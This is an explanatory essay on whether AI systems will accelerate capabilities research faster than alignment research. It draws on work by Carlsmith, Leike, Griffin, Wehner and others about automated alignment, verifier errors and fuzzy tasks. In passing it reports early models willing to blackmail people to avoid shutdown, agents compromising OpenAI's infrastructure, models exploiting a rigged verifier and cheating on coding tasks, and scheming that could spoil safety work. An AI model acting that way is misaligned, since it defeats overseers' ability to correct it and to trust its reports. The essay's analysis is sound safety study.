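# AI Systems That Are Better at Building AI Than at Aligning It

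## What the gap is and why the order of automation matters

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now use AI systems to do part of their own research. Some of this research makes the next system more powerful, and the rest is meant to keep it safe. An AI system could become excellent at designing more capable AI but remain poor at finding ways to get AI to do what its developers intend. AI systems would then gain power faster than people or other AI systems worked out how to make them safe.

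People overlook this possibility when they speak of AI as having a single level of ability. A reader commenting on *AI for AI safety*, an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, called this an obvious oversimplification, though a reasonable one for a toy model. It is too simple for a question about two kinds of research. A capability profile, which describes how good a system is at each kind of task, is more useful. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had an uneven profile at the start of 2026. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, reported in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that Claude wrote almost all research code and read most of the test transcripts, but that he and his colleagues had made little progress on hard tasks with no clear criterion of success.

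### Capabilities, alignment and control

Capabilities research, or AI design, is work that enables AI systems to do more, or to do the same things with fewer resources. In a typical project, an engineer rewrites part of the training code, trains one small model with the old code and another with the new, and keeps the change if the new code produces the same test score with less computing power.

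Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, and to check whether they do. An everyday example is the audit that Leike describes. One AI model places the model being tested in an invented situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it can avert only by harming people, and another model grades its behaviour. Most early models that went through heavy reinforcement learning (training by reward) were willing to blackmail people to avoid being discontinued. Anthropic's researchers made training data to counter this kind of misbehaviour, and from September 2025 it almost disappeared from their tests of new models.

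Control refers to measures meant to keep an AI system from causing serious harm even if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues something its developers did not intend. One example is a program that reads a coding agent's commands and alerts a person to suspicious ones. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company shut down a service that training depended on, restored it with tighter restrictions and extended its monitoring. Those steps limited what the agents could do, whatever they were trying to achieve.

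Capabilities research and alignment research overlap. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model toward the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Researchers developed it as an alignment method, but it also made chatbots far more useful. Leike has argued that the two kinds of research are not always distinct, and that many insights from capabilities research will help with alignment. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, a critical essay, accepts the overlap but argues that shared insights may lead to unaligned systems before aligned ones, because unaligned systems are much easier to build.

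Capabilities research and alignment research overlap, but they differ in what counts as success. A faster training algorithm makes a system more powerful whatever its goals are. Alignment research has to establish what a system would do if people could no longer check its work. A company can build an excellent product without knowing this, because the system may behave well and earn money as long as people can check it. The two kinds of research overlap most in the skills they require, such as writing code and running experiments, so an AI that is good at those will help with both. A gap arises to the extent that alignment research requires something more.

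### The plan that the gap threatens

The gap matters so much because many people are counting on AI to do the alignment research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues) describes a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), in which AI agents take over a growing share of alignment research as they improve. The motive is speed. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith) describes one feedback loop in which AI helps build more capable AI, and another in which AI helps people handle more capable AI safely. If the first loop runs on fast and plentiful AI labour while the second still depends on scarce human researchers, the humans will probably run out of time.

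Leike set out the plan in 2022, when he worked at OpenAI, and called it a minimal viable product for alignment, after the business term for the simplest version of a product that is already useful. People would build an AI system aligned and capable enough to speed up research on aligning its successors, instead of having to solve the alignment of superintelligence once and for all. The system would not need to be smarter than the best human experts, since it could work faster and try many ideas in parallel. Leike also expected people to find it easier to judge an alignment idea than to come up with one. He acknowledged that a system close to this one might speed up AI progress in general more than alignment, because much of the daily work in empirical alignment research resembles other machine-learning research. But he thought the automation of machine-learning research would very likely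 come anyway.

Carlsmith later defined the minimal product more strictly, as a system that safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argues that building it is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. So if people could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could also build this system and then have its help. They might still be able to build it even if an aligned superintelligence were too hard for them to build unaided.

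That argument compares difficulties but leaves open what else AI can do by the time the lesser system arrives. Carlsmith expects that AI able to take control from humanity would also be able to do alignment research at the level of top experts, since it would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for itself. This expectation could fail if AI capabilities are lopsided. Systems might then be dangerous, or design dangerous successors, before they were any good at the research the plan relies on.

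OpenAI turned the plan into a programme in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. Its goal was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". To align that first researcher, the team would develop a training method for tasks that humans find hard to evaluate, using AI systems to help evaluate them. It would then automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in a model's internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods detected them. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years, and aimed to solve the core technical problems in the same period.

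In May 2024, less than a year after the team was formed, Sutskever and Leike left and OpenAI disbanded the group of about 25 people. According to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, cited by Kahn (2024) in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous...*, the team never received anything close to the promised share, and OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. One of them said that nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant an equal amount each year or a little in each of the first three years and most of it in the fourth. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. The episode is weak evidence on whether the plan can work, because the team never got to try it at the intended scale.

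Leike moved to Anthropic and kept pursuing the plan. In January 2026 he wrote that the automated alignment researcher was "in sight". He now describes the task as building a model that is as good as his team at alignment research and that the team trusts more than itself to do the work well. That model would then take on the harder problem of aligning superintelligence. In August 2026 Anthropic had Claude look for training fixes to ten kinds of alignment failure without human direction at each step. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) justifies such work on the grounds that safety research has to keep pace as AI begins to build itself.

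In 2023 OpenAI wanted to build an automated alignment researcher. By September 2026 its goal had widened to an automated AI researcher, due by March 2028, that would advance "deep learning and alignment" under human supervision. One system would do both kinds of research, and how much each benefited would depend largely on the system's strengths and weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot assume progress in alignment will keep up. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined its board, thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and that the hope is for AIs to find the solution during the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI rapidly accelerates its own development (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

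### Which research speeds up first

How much the plan can achieve depends on timing. In *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, Jan Wehner illustrates this with two invented scenarios.

In the first scenario, AI has made capabilities research ten times faster by 2030, so AI abilities improve about as much in one year as they did between 2015 and 2025. Alignment research depends on new conceptual insights and has few clear signals of success, so AI doesn't speed it up much until 2032. In the second scenario, alignment research speeds up first. AI contributes to many areas of research in 2030 and helps solve key problems in alignment theory and in the study of models' internal workings that year. Capabilities research depends mostly on ever larger amounts of computing power, so it gains little from the extra labour and continues at its old pace. By the time AI starts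 to accelerate it in 2032, researchers have already solved key safety problems.

Wehner defines a tenfold research speedup as a field making in one year, with AI's help, the progress that would take ten years with current tools. This does not require full automation. The number is arbitrary, and he thinks his conclusions would stay roughly the same for any factor between two and thirty. Because progress accumulates, even a short delay can matter a lot. If the tenfold pace held for the two years between 2030 and 2032, capabilities research in the first scenario would gain twenty years' worth of progress at the old rate, while alignment research would gain about two. In the second scenario, the figures are reversed.

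The second scenario is safer, though perhaps by less than those figures suggest. Safety results from the systems of 2030 may not carry over to much stronger ones. The order would also matter less if an advance in AI sped up every area of research at nearly the same time, a possibility Wehner raises against his own framing.

Wehner forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will speed up first. He rated five areas of capabilities research and five of safety research on how readily automation would accelerate them. The capabilities areas averaged 6.45 out of 10, and the safety areas averaged 5.21. The two groups overlap, since control research and tests for dangerous capabilities both scored higher than work on better algorithms for pre-training (the first and largest stage of a model's training), where limited computing power slows progress. Alignment theory scored lowest by a wide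 margin, at 4.04. The ratings combine Wehner's judgement with those of several AI models. He spent about a week on the exercise and asks readers to take its conclusions lightly.

### Three types of automated alignment work

That spread among the safety areas suggests that "alignment research" is too broad a category. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides the work by what it would take to automate it.

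Empirical alignment research means designing and running experiments, given some idea of what the researchers are aiming for. An AI agent might test which training methods raise a model's score on an honesty benchmark. Conceptual alignment research is theoretical or judgement-driven work on what the aim should be, how to reach it and how to measure it. Direct alignment work makes a particular AI system more aligned, for example by checking its training data for material that rewards bad behaviour, or by supervising it during training. Cotton-Barratt compares the empirical type to science and the direct type to engineering.

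Cotton-Barratt counts the design of metrics and benchmarks as conceptual rather than empirical research. This is surprising because the people who run alignment experiments currently devise the measurements too, and this is often the hardest part of their job. He classifies it this way because of how automation is likely to proceed. Once an agent has a score to improve, it can try one training method after another and see which works. But further gains on that score can't show whether it captures honesty or only the appearance of honesty on that test. Conceptual work in general lacks a verifiable signal of progress, so it is easy to imagine AI automating the rest of empirical research and leaving the choice of measurements to people.

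If this is right, the gap separates some parts of alignment research from others. The abilities needed for empirical alignment research and capabilities research overlap very heavily, so Cotton-Barratt expects AI to become capable of both at about the same time and sees little need to speed up the empirical alignment work. He would put the effort into what complements it, above all better specifications of what to measure. Running many experiments with poor measurements could even do harm. If developers are better at devising training that produces aligned systems than at measuring alignment, optimising for the best available metric could give worse results than following their best guess about training.

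He thinks automating conceptual research well would come close to solving the whole problem, because the AI could then prepare the other types of work and judge how far to trust the results. Direct work could in principle make a given system entirely safe, but it would be hard to be very confident of that without conceptual progress, and the question would arise again with each new generation of AI.

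### Two questions to keep apart

People arguing about this plan can easily confuse the question of whether to use AI for safety work once it exists with the question of whether the hope of that help justifies building stronger AI.

In the first decision, the system's abilities are already fixed. Its developer can use it for alignment research, capabilities research or products, and has to ask whether its contribution to safety is worth the cost and the risk of error. If the system is poor at alignment research, its help is worth less but may still be useful. The second decision determines what abilities the system will have. A stronger system may be better at alignment research, but it may also be harder to control. If it is better at capabilities research than at alignment research, it will speed up the design of its successors more than the work of making them safe.

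Carlsmith draws this distinction in reply to the worry that using AI for safety will accelerate AI in general. He points out that such efforts can focus on using AI labour heavily once it is available, without making it arrive sooner. But he thinks it will often be worth speeding up applications that are especially relevant to safety, and he doubts that safety-minded groups add much to the enormous sums already going into capabilities. He also concedes that the plan could give cover to people who want to push ahead with dangerous development.

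OpenAI cites possible help with alignment as one reason to build an automated AI researcher, but adds that this does not settle whether to pursue rapid self-improvement by AI. *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous*, an essay against the whole approach, argues that companies relying on slightly superhuman AI to solve alignment are admitting that they cannot solve it themselves and are staking the outcome on an untried technique. This objection applies mainly to the decision about rapid self-improvement, since someone who accepts it in full could still want existing models to work on alignment. Supporting the use of AI for alignment research does not settle that decision either. In a later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith argues that even if AIs took over most or even all alignment research, the result would still depend on how long they had before more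 powerful systems arrived.

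## How feedback makes capabilities research easier to learn

Wehner expects capabilities research to speed up first, and one reason to expect this is how AI systems acquire skills. Developers score what a model does and train it to score higher, so it learns fastest on tasks that are easy to score correctly. Engineers can usually measure whether a change makes training more efficient, but researchers have no comparable way to measure whether a model will stay honest once it is much smarter than its supervisors.

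### How a checked answer becomes a skill

Much of the recent progress in AI reasoning comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which means training a model on problems whose answers a program can check. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, set out the usual recipe. The model receives a problem and writes several answers to it. A verifier compares each answer with an answer key, or runs the code in it against a set of tests, and awards 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The training algorithm then works out how much better or worse each answer did than the rest of its group:

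advantage = (reward of this answer − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing answer about −0.6. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the passing answers more likely and the failing ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages. Over many thousands of problems, the habits of reasoning that tend to produce passing answers become more common, even if nobody could identify them.

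Under the same formula, the model learns nothing from a problem if all eight answers fail or all eight pass, because every reward then equals the average and every advantage is zero. Developers therefore need problems that the model sometimes solves. If nobody can score the task, developers can't use the formula, but they can still have the model imitate good examples. Carlsmith points out, however, that alignment is a young field, with few examples to copy and few experts to give feedback.

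The AI researcher Jason Wei proposes a rule of thumb in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. A task suits training if everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check closely tracks real quality, and solutions can be ranked from better to worse. Wei gives inventing a diet as an example of a task that is hard to verify. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether that did people any good. He expects a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much smarter at the tasks that are easy to check.

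Capabilities research meets most of Wei's conditions. Comparing old and new training code gives an objective number closely tied to what the company wants, but it takes far longer than a few seconds. An honesty test for a current model is quicker, and thousands of copies can run at once, but its score is only weakly linked to what researchers most want to know, which is how a later, stronger model will behave when it matters.

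People who work with AI systems report the pattern that Wei's rule predicts. According to *benchmarking real work*, a 2026 post about testing AI on software tasks, models do much better when they can tell for themselves whether they have finished a task adequately. The post calls this common lore and cites strong results in mathematics as support. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AIs that seem to barely try on tasks that are very hard to check, such as conceptual writing. These are practitioners' impressions, and weak effort could have causes other than a lack of rewards.

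### What happens when the score is wrong

Even in mathematics and programming, verifiers make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi found that programs checking mathematical answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones, often because of notation or formatting. Tests of computer code tend to err by accepting incorrect code. An automated attacker found a repair known to be wrong that still passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs.

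The damage depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can learn to trigger the errors. Take random errors first. Let *a* be the chance that the verifier passes a wrong answer, and *b* the chance that it fails a right one. A right answer then passes with probability 1 − *b* and a wrong one with probability *a*, so being right raises the expected reward by

J = 1 − *a* − *b*.

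In theory, a model learns at a rate proportional to J, so it stops learning when J is zero and gets worse when J is negative. Models can still learn from surprisingly noisy rewards. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which lowered J to 0.2. The model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were clean. A different model collapsed when researchers reversed only 30%, so the theory is a rough guide.

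Errors that a model can exploit are much worse. In another experiment, researchers rigged a verifier for arithmetic problems to pass any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to use the word and ended up solving only 0.6% of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 85.6% with a sound verifier.

A developer watching only the reward would have thought training was going well. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses why. The reward measures the share of answers the verifier accepts, which is the share that are right plus the share that are wrong but accepted. If 50 of every 100 answers are right at the start and another 10 are wrong but accepted, and later 40 are right and 30 are wrong but accepted, the reward rises from 60% to 70% while correctness falls from 50% to 40%.

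Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can tell from the training record alone, however complete, whether some of the answers a verifier accepts are wrong. They compare two possible worlds with the same verifier, one where every accepted answer is right and one where some are wrong. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so training runs the same way and leaves the same logs, and an alarm based on those logs would go off equally often. The proof assumes that the verifier never rejects a right answer and that the record contains no other information about correctness. When they added such information by auditing some of the accepted answers for correctness, they could train a language model to give fewer wrong-but-accepted answers and more right ones.

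An audit requires a person or system that can tell whether an answer is right. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* that outside mathematics and code, nobody measures how far a verifier is from the true objective, so nobody can tell whether a rising reward reflects real improvement or a hack. To study the problem, they had to build an artificial setting in which they could compute the true reward exactly. To audit research on aligning superintelligence, the auditor would already have to know whether the method works.

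### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

In November 2024, Leike distinguished crisp tasks from fuzzy ones in his newsletter, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. Bowkis and colleagues apply this distinction to research. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Most research tasks fall between the two.

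A fuzzy task can still be easy to supervise. Few people could write a rule for recognising a bus in a photograph, but almost everyone can tell whether somebody else has recognised one. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about hard-to-supervise tasks, fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that most nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. Good physicists misjudged the evidence for decades, until Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiments and Einstein's 1905 theory forced them to give up the idea.

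Many tasks that look well defined involve judgment calls. For example, an AI agent that tests another model for bad behaviour must choose which behaviours to look for, how to construct the test situation, how to interpret an ambiguous transcript and what to report. Anyone who relies on the report is also relying on those choices.

Fuzzy tasks occur in both kinds of research, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that they are especially common in alignment. Capabilities researchers usually target properties that are easy to measure, so they can train a model, run a benchmark, change the training process and repeat. The equivalent test in alignment would be to see whether a deployed model takes a misaligned action, but researchers can't safely wait for that. Instead they use alignment proxies, such as honesty tests and measurements of a model's internal workings, and then judge what the results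 imply about alignment itself, which is a fuzzy task even when each test gives a precise score.

Whether a task is fuzzy also depends partly on who is attempting it. In *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a researcher gave 12 models from a three-year period the same piece of research to reproduce. The earliest models were so far from succeeding that an automatic check would have had nothing to grade, and the task would have looked unverifiable. Later attempts were good enough to score. Other tasks are hard to verify only because checking them is expensive, and a commenter on *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* expects AI to take over these much sooner than tasks that are hard to verify for other reasons. Much of the difficulty in capabilities research seems to be expense. For example, a company can learn whether an idea still works in a very large training run by paying for the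 run.

### Carlsmith's three grades of research

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it, and his three grades cut across the line between capabilities and alignment.

The easiest kind of research to evaluate is what he calls "number go up" research, which tries to improve a precise quantity. His standard example is a model's error in predicting internet text. Capabilities research has many such numbers, and he suspects this is why people think of it as uniquely easy to automate. Alignment research has some too, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks or flatters its users.

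Normal empirical science takes more judgement. Biologists have to judge whether an experiment was well designed, whether the interpretation fits earlier results and what to try next, and they can't settle those questions with a single number. Carlsmith nevertheless thinks people have a good record of evaluating such work, because they can test predictions against experiments and sometimes check the reasoning formally. Fields make less progress when these checks are weak. Neuroscientists, for example, have limited access to the living brain, and economists often can't run controlled experiments. Carlsmith places much of alignment research in this grade, along with the parts of capabilities research that require creativity and the interpretation of data.

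In conceptual research, people reach a view by thinking and arguing, without experiments or formal proofs, and no later result shows who was right. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy and futurism. In alignment, he includes the early proposals for scalable oversight, models of how AI could become dangerous, and overall safety strategies. He thinks humans have a fairly weak record of evaluating such work, since disagreements persist for so long.

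We can't tell from Carlsmith's grades alone how hard each type of work will be to automate. Conceptual work could even be easier in some respects, because it doesn't have to wait for experiments, and he already finds AI systems useful for thinking through philosophical questions. Work can also change grade. For example, researchers could once only theorise about AI systems that deceive their trainers, but they can now test some of those ideas on real models.

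Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI as good at alignment research as top human experts without major conceptual advances that they can't test. If he is right, the fuzziest part of the field matters less at the start, and automated empirical research could then help develop ways to evaluate the rest. But he concedes that any adequate argument for such a system's safety is partly conceptual, because even after many sound experiments, somebody has to use judgement to combine different kinds of evidence into one assessment of risk.

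### Getting what people can measure

The worry about measurement predates current training methods. Christiano argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that machine learning would make people better at getting what they can measure, and that this could slowly lead to catastrophe.

He begins with a voter named Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep whatever works. Someone who wants to help Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice can't rely on trial and error, because Bob's vote doesn't show whether the help was good. The helper has to understand what would make Alice a good choice. Data is still useful, but the helper needs some understanding to learn the right things from it.

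Christiano lists similar pairs of goals. For example, reducing reported crimes is easier to measure than preventing crime, and raising people's reported satisfaction is easier to measure than helping them live good lives. The measurable goals are already easier for people to pursue, and machine learning widens the difference because it can search an enormous number of strategies for the one that scores best. People will use the measurable goals as stand-ins for what they care about, and Christiano expects the two to diverge over time.

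He was writing about the whole of society, but the argument also applies to research. Capabilities researchers can check their work against a benchmark score, much as the persuader can check his against Bob's vote. Reviewers' approval of an alignment paper is more like a reported crime rate, which can fall while actual crime rises. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* gives the example of a software executive who pays staff to reduce the number of error messages. The staff fix some faults but stop others from producing messages, so those go unnoticed and unrepaired. The essay argues that training AI on human approval similarly removes some problems and makes others harder to notice.

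Christiano's argument doesn't imply that capabilities research measures the right things. He gives profit as an example of a measure that can diverge from what it stands for, in this case value to consumers. A company can still make rapid progress on its benchmarks and revenue, whether or not these reflect anyone's real interests.

### The test that nobody can run safely

Charlie Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, adds that the feedback itself can be dangerous. He asks whether automation can speed up alignment research as much as capabilities research. He wrote the note for his colleagues on the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and says it mostly distils other people's ideas.

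Griffin starts with a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. The most direct way to find out whether a drug works is to give it to patients, but if the drug fails, the patient may die. Testing it on cells in a petri dish is safe, but the cells may not respond as a patient would. Capabilities and alignment research both face this trade-off, but Griffin claims it is much harsher in alignment.

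He argues that the tradeoff between direct feedback and risk can be mild in capabilities research, and imagines three ways to train an AI to be economically productive. A developer could reward it for increasing the value of a virtual trading wallet, for increasing the value of a real one, or for raising a company's valuation by any legal means. Each option gives more direct feedback than the one before, but also carries more financial and legal risk. That risk can rise gradually, however. Losing pretend money costs nothing, and even an irresponsible firm that went straight to the last option might get several rounds of feedback before it ran into serious trouble.

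Gradual risk also helps with fuzzy tasks. Griffin's example is writing a good document on company culture. Experts may never agree on what makes one good, but if it helps the company, some of the benefit should eventually show up in profit. Similarly, it is hard to tell in advance whether a vague idea in capabilities research is good, but if it is, models built with it will do better on benchmarks. The feedback may be late and infrequent, but it does arrive, and nobody has to risk a disaster to get it. Griffin notes that this doesn't make automated capabilities research safe, since the resulting system could still be misaligned.

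The most direct test of a method for aligning superintelligence would be to build a superintelligence using the method, let it act freely and see what happened. If the method failed, the result could be a catastrophe that left nobody able to correct the method and try again. Safer measures are available, but they may not show whether a method works. For example, a developer could train AI to produce alignment research that looks good to human evaluators, but the research might not be sound. Griffin describes a scenario in which an early and very capable AI provides a convincing alignment method that can be checked conclusively only by building the superintelligence it is meant to align.

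Such a task is unsafe to verify, meaning that people could observe its real outcome only by risking a catastrophe. The task can still be precise. For example, whether a system would seize power if it had the chance is a yes-or-no question, and everyone would agree on the answer once they saw it. Griffin suggests that a lack of safe feedback is part of what makes a task fuzzy. Rare rewards may be another part, but he thinks they affect capabilities research and alignment research more equally.

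Griffin concludes that if the difference in feedback persists as AI systems improve their successors, automated alignment could fail even if the alignment problem has a solution. He qualifies his comparison of how fast capabilities and alignment research advance, because no common unit measures progress in both. The outcome depends on whether people have solved alignment for a given level of capability by the time systems reach that level.

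His argument also shows a limit to Carlsmith's optimism about empirical alignment research. People may be able to tell a good alignment experiment from a bad one, as they can in biology, and still not know whether a result from a model they can supervise will hold for one they can't. Bowkis and colleagues point out that ordinary science survives errors of judgement because later experiments expose them. In alignment, the deployment of a misaligned system could be what exposes the error.

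Medicine handles a similar trade-off with intermediate steps, such as animal studies and small trials with volunteers. These work because a failure harms a limited number of people and the next group of patients resembles the last. Whether Griffin is right depends largely on whether alignment has similar intermediate steps.

### Replies to the argument

Researchers can make misaligned models on purpose. For example, they might train a model to pursue a hidden aim, then see whether another team's methods uncover it. Because they know the right answer, they can score the methods, and they can do so safely if the model is weak or well contained. This turns part of an unsafe-to-verify task into a crisp one. The models don't have to be weak, since Leike writes in *Alignment is not solved* that it would be pretty easy to make an evil version of Claude that is as smart as the real one and as capable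 of acting on its own.

This reply succeeds only if misalignment that researchers put in deliberately resembles misalignment that arises by accident, which is uncertain. Misalignment produced by a short course of training might be shallower and easier to find than misalignment that developed over the whole of a model's training. The methods also have to keep working on stronger models than the ones researchers tested them on. Bowkis and colleagues therefore count experiments on deliberately misaligned models among the alignment proxies. Like animal studies in medicine, these experiments are much better than tests in a petri dish but still require a judgement about how far the results transfer.

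Another reply is that AI progress is continuous. If each generation of AI is only slightly more capable than the last, what researchers learn from one should mostly apply to the next, and they never have to leap from harmless systems to superintelligence. A reader who commented on Griffin's note argues that progress has been rapid but very continuous, and that the gaps between models have shrunk as companies release them more often. Leike similarly sees the path to an automated alignment researcher as a series of small improvements, and expects his team to understand its work because alignment research is their field. Blackmail nearly disappeared from Anthropic's tests in 2025, which supports this view.

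This reply holds only if dangerous tendencies first appear in systems too weak to do much harm, in a form people can recognise, and early enough for them to respond. A smooth rise in ability doesn't guarantee that. Leike's evidence comes from models whose outputs people could still read and understand. He expects that many current methods will no longer work the same way once people can't do this, and compares the result to improving a score on a test that "you can't look at and don't fully trust". If AI rapidly accelerates its own development, several small steps may also pass before anyone has studied the first. And a system's opportunity to cause a catastrophe could appear quite suddenly, even if its abilities had grown smoothly.

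The same commenter observes that people also find alignment hard without a measurable goal. This is true, and it is a reason not to treat human alignment research as a standard of reliability. The gap remains, though, because Griffin's argument is about how much automation speeds up each field, and training on feedback can speed up capabilities research well beyond its human pace. To argue that alignment research can keep up, one would have to show that AI can speed it up by a similar amount without that feedback, or that people can supply the missing measurements.

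Taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing, is a problem for capabilities research too. Carlsmith argues that the field involves far more than raising a score, and that models already cheat on the coding tasks central to it. If poor feedback on such skills also holds back automated capabilities research, the gap will be smaller than Griffin fears. That will happen only if delayed feedback is too slow or too expensive to teach taste. It may be, because some ideas can only really be tested with a very large training run, and a company can't afford thousands of those.

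But a lack of taste may not hold AI back for long. Leike suggests letting models try many ideas, including ones an experienced researcher would dismiss, then filtering the findings and having the models replicate the most interesting ones. This could help alignment research wherever findings can be filtered reliably. Leike thinks this is already possible in several areas, including control, where an AI can play the attacker to test whether the safeguards hold. Capabilities researchers can filter findings reliably in much more of their work, so they could benefit more from the same strategy.

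Carlsmith is somewhat comforted that companies want AI to do well on fuzzy tasks of all kinds, from designing products to curing cancer. They have strong commercial reasons to develop better ways of evaluating such work, and alignment researchers could use the same methods. However, he thinks the methods might arrive too late in an intelligence explosion, after AI has automated capabilities research but before it can do science in general. He adds that companies could make a great deal of money with methods that miss some bad work, as long as they could fix the consequences when they showed up later, but alignment research needs methods that work even when mistakes can't be fixed afterward.

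## Other forces that widen or narrow the gap

Feedback may be the strongest reason to expect capabilities research to speed up first, but how much AI speeds up a field also depends on whether the field is short of computing power or labour, whether its work is mostly engineering or insight, how long its tasks take, how much training data it offers, and how much companies want to automate it. AI systems might also do safety work badly on purpose. Of these forces, only the need for computing power clearly favours safety research. However, some people expect the skills behind both kinds of research to improve together, which would keep the gap small.

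### Wehner's model

Wehner's forecast in *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* rests on a model that quantifies these forces. He chose seven factors and weighted each by how important he judged it. He then rated his ten areas of research on every factor from 1 to 10, where 10 means the factor makes the area very easy to speed up.

To rate an area, he skimmed some of its papers and read AI-written reports on what its researchers do day to day. He counted papers on Google Scholar to judge how much data there was, and had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate ten papers per area for insight. He also asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to rate every factor. His judgement makes up five eighths of each final number, and the models' ratings the rest.

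The table gives his ratings, with the weights in brackets. A high rating for computing means an area is short of labour rather than computing power, and a high rating for scheming means scheming is unlikely to spoil the work. The first five areas are safety research and the last five are capabilities research. Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps. Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pre-training.

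| Area | Task length (1.0) | Engineering, not insight (1.5) | Data (0.2) | Feedback (2.5) | Computing (2.5) | Scheming (0.4) | Incentive (0.5) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 7.62 | 4.56 | 4.88 | 3.88 | 7.88 | 2.00 | 3.88 | 5.53 |
| Alignment theory | 2.12 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 1.38 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 1.88 | 4.04 |
| Scalable oversight | 4.00 | 5.00 | 2.25 | 3.88 | 6.75 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 4.76 |
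| AI control | 6.25 | 6.06 | 2.00 | 4.38 | 8.12 | 1.00 | 4.62 | 5.78 |
| Dangerous-capability tests | 7.62 | 7.56 | 4.12 | 3.62 | 7.62 | 1.00 | 5.38 | 5.93 |
| Pre-training algorithms | 3.12 | 6.12 | 7.75 | 7.50 | 2.12 | 9.00 | 9.38 | 5.37 |
| Post-training methods | 5.00 | 6.75 | 7.00 | 7.38 | 4.38 | 7.00 | 9.38 | 6.21 |
| Data generation | 6.12 | 8.86 | 6.38 | 6.00 | 3.88 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 6.22 |
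| Agent scaffolding | 7.50 | 7.50 | 5.88 | 7.50 | 6.62 | 9.00 | 8.75 | 7.35 |
| Training efficiency | 6.12 | 6.23 | 7.00 | 9.12 | 5.25 | 9.00 | 9.12 | 7.09 |

To get an area's score, multiply each rating by its weight, add up the results and divide by the sum of the weights, which is 8.6. For AI control, this gives

6.25 + 9.09 + 0.40 + 10.95 + 20.30 + 0.40 + 2.31 = 49.70, and 49.70 ÷ 8.6 = 5.78.

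The averages of 5.21 for safety and 6.45 for capabilities come from these scores.

### Where the lead comes from

Capabilities research leads by 1.24 points, or about 10.7 before dividing by 8.6. Comparing each factor's average across the five areas on each side shows how much it contributes to that lead.

| Factor | Safety average | Capabilities average | Weight | Effect on the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
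| Feedback | 3.43 | 7.50 | 2.5 | +10.18 |
| Engineering, not insight | 4.94 | 7.09 | 1.5 | +3.23 |
| Scheming | 1.20 | 8.60 | 0.4 | +2.96 |
| Incentive | 3.95 | 9.13 | 0.5 | +2.59 |
| Data | 3.25 | 6.80 | 0.2 | +0.71 |
| Task length | 5.52 | 5.57 | 1.0 | +0.05 |
| Computing | 8.07 | 4.45 | 2.5 | −9.06 |
| Total | | | | +10.66 |

Feedback adds almost as much as capabilities research's entire net lead. Computing subtracts about 9.1 points and the other five factors together add about 9.5, so they roughly cancel out. Without feedback, capabilities research would lead by only about 0.08 on the ten-point scale.

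Each extra unit of weight on computing reduces the lead by 3.62 points. The other six factors add 19.72 in total, so raising the weight on computing from 2.5 to about 5.4 (19.72 ÷ 3.62) would erase the lead. Someone who thought computing mattered a little more than twice as much as feedback would forecast the opposite order. Smaller changes to two weights, with computing at 4 and feedback at 1.5, would shrink the lead to about 0.13. Wehner says that his conclusions are sensitive to the weights and that he is quite uncertain about them.

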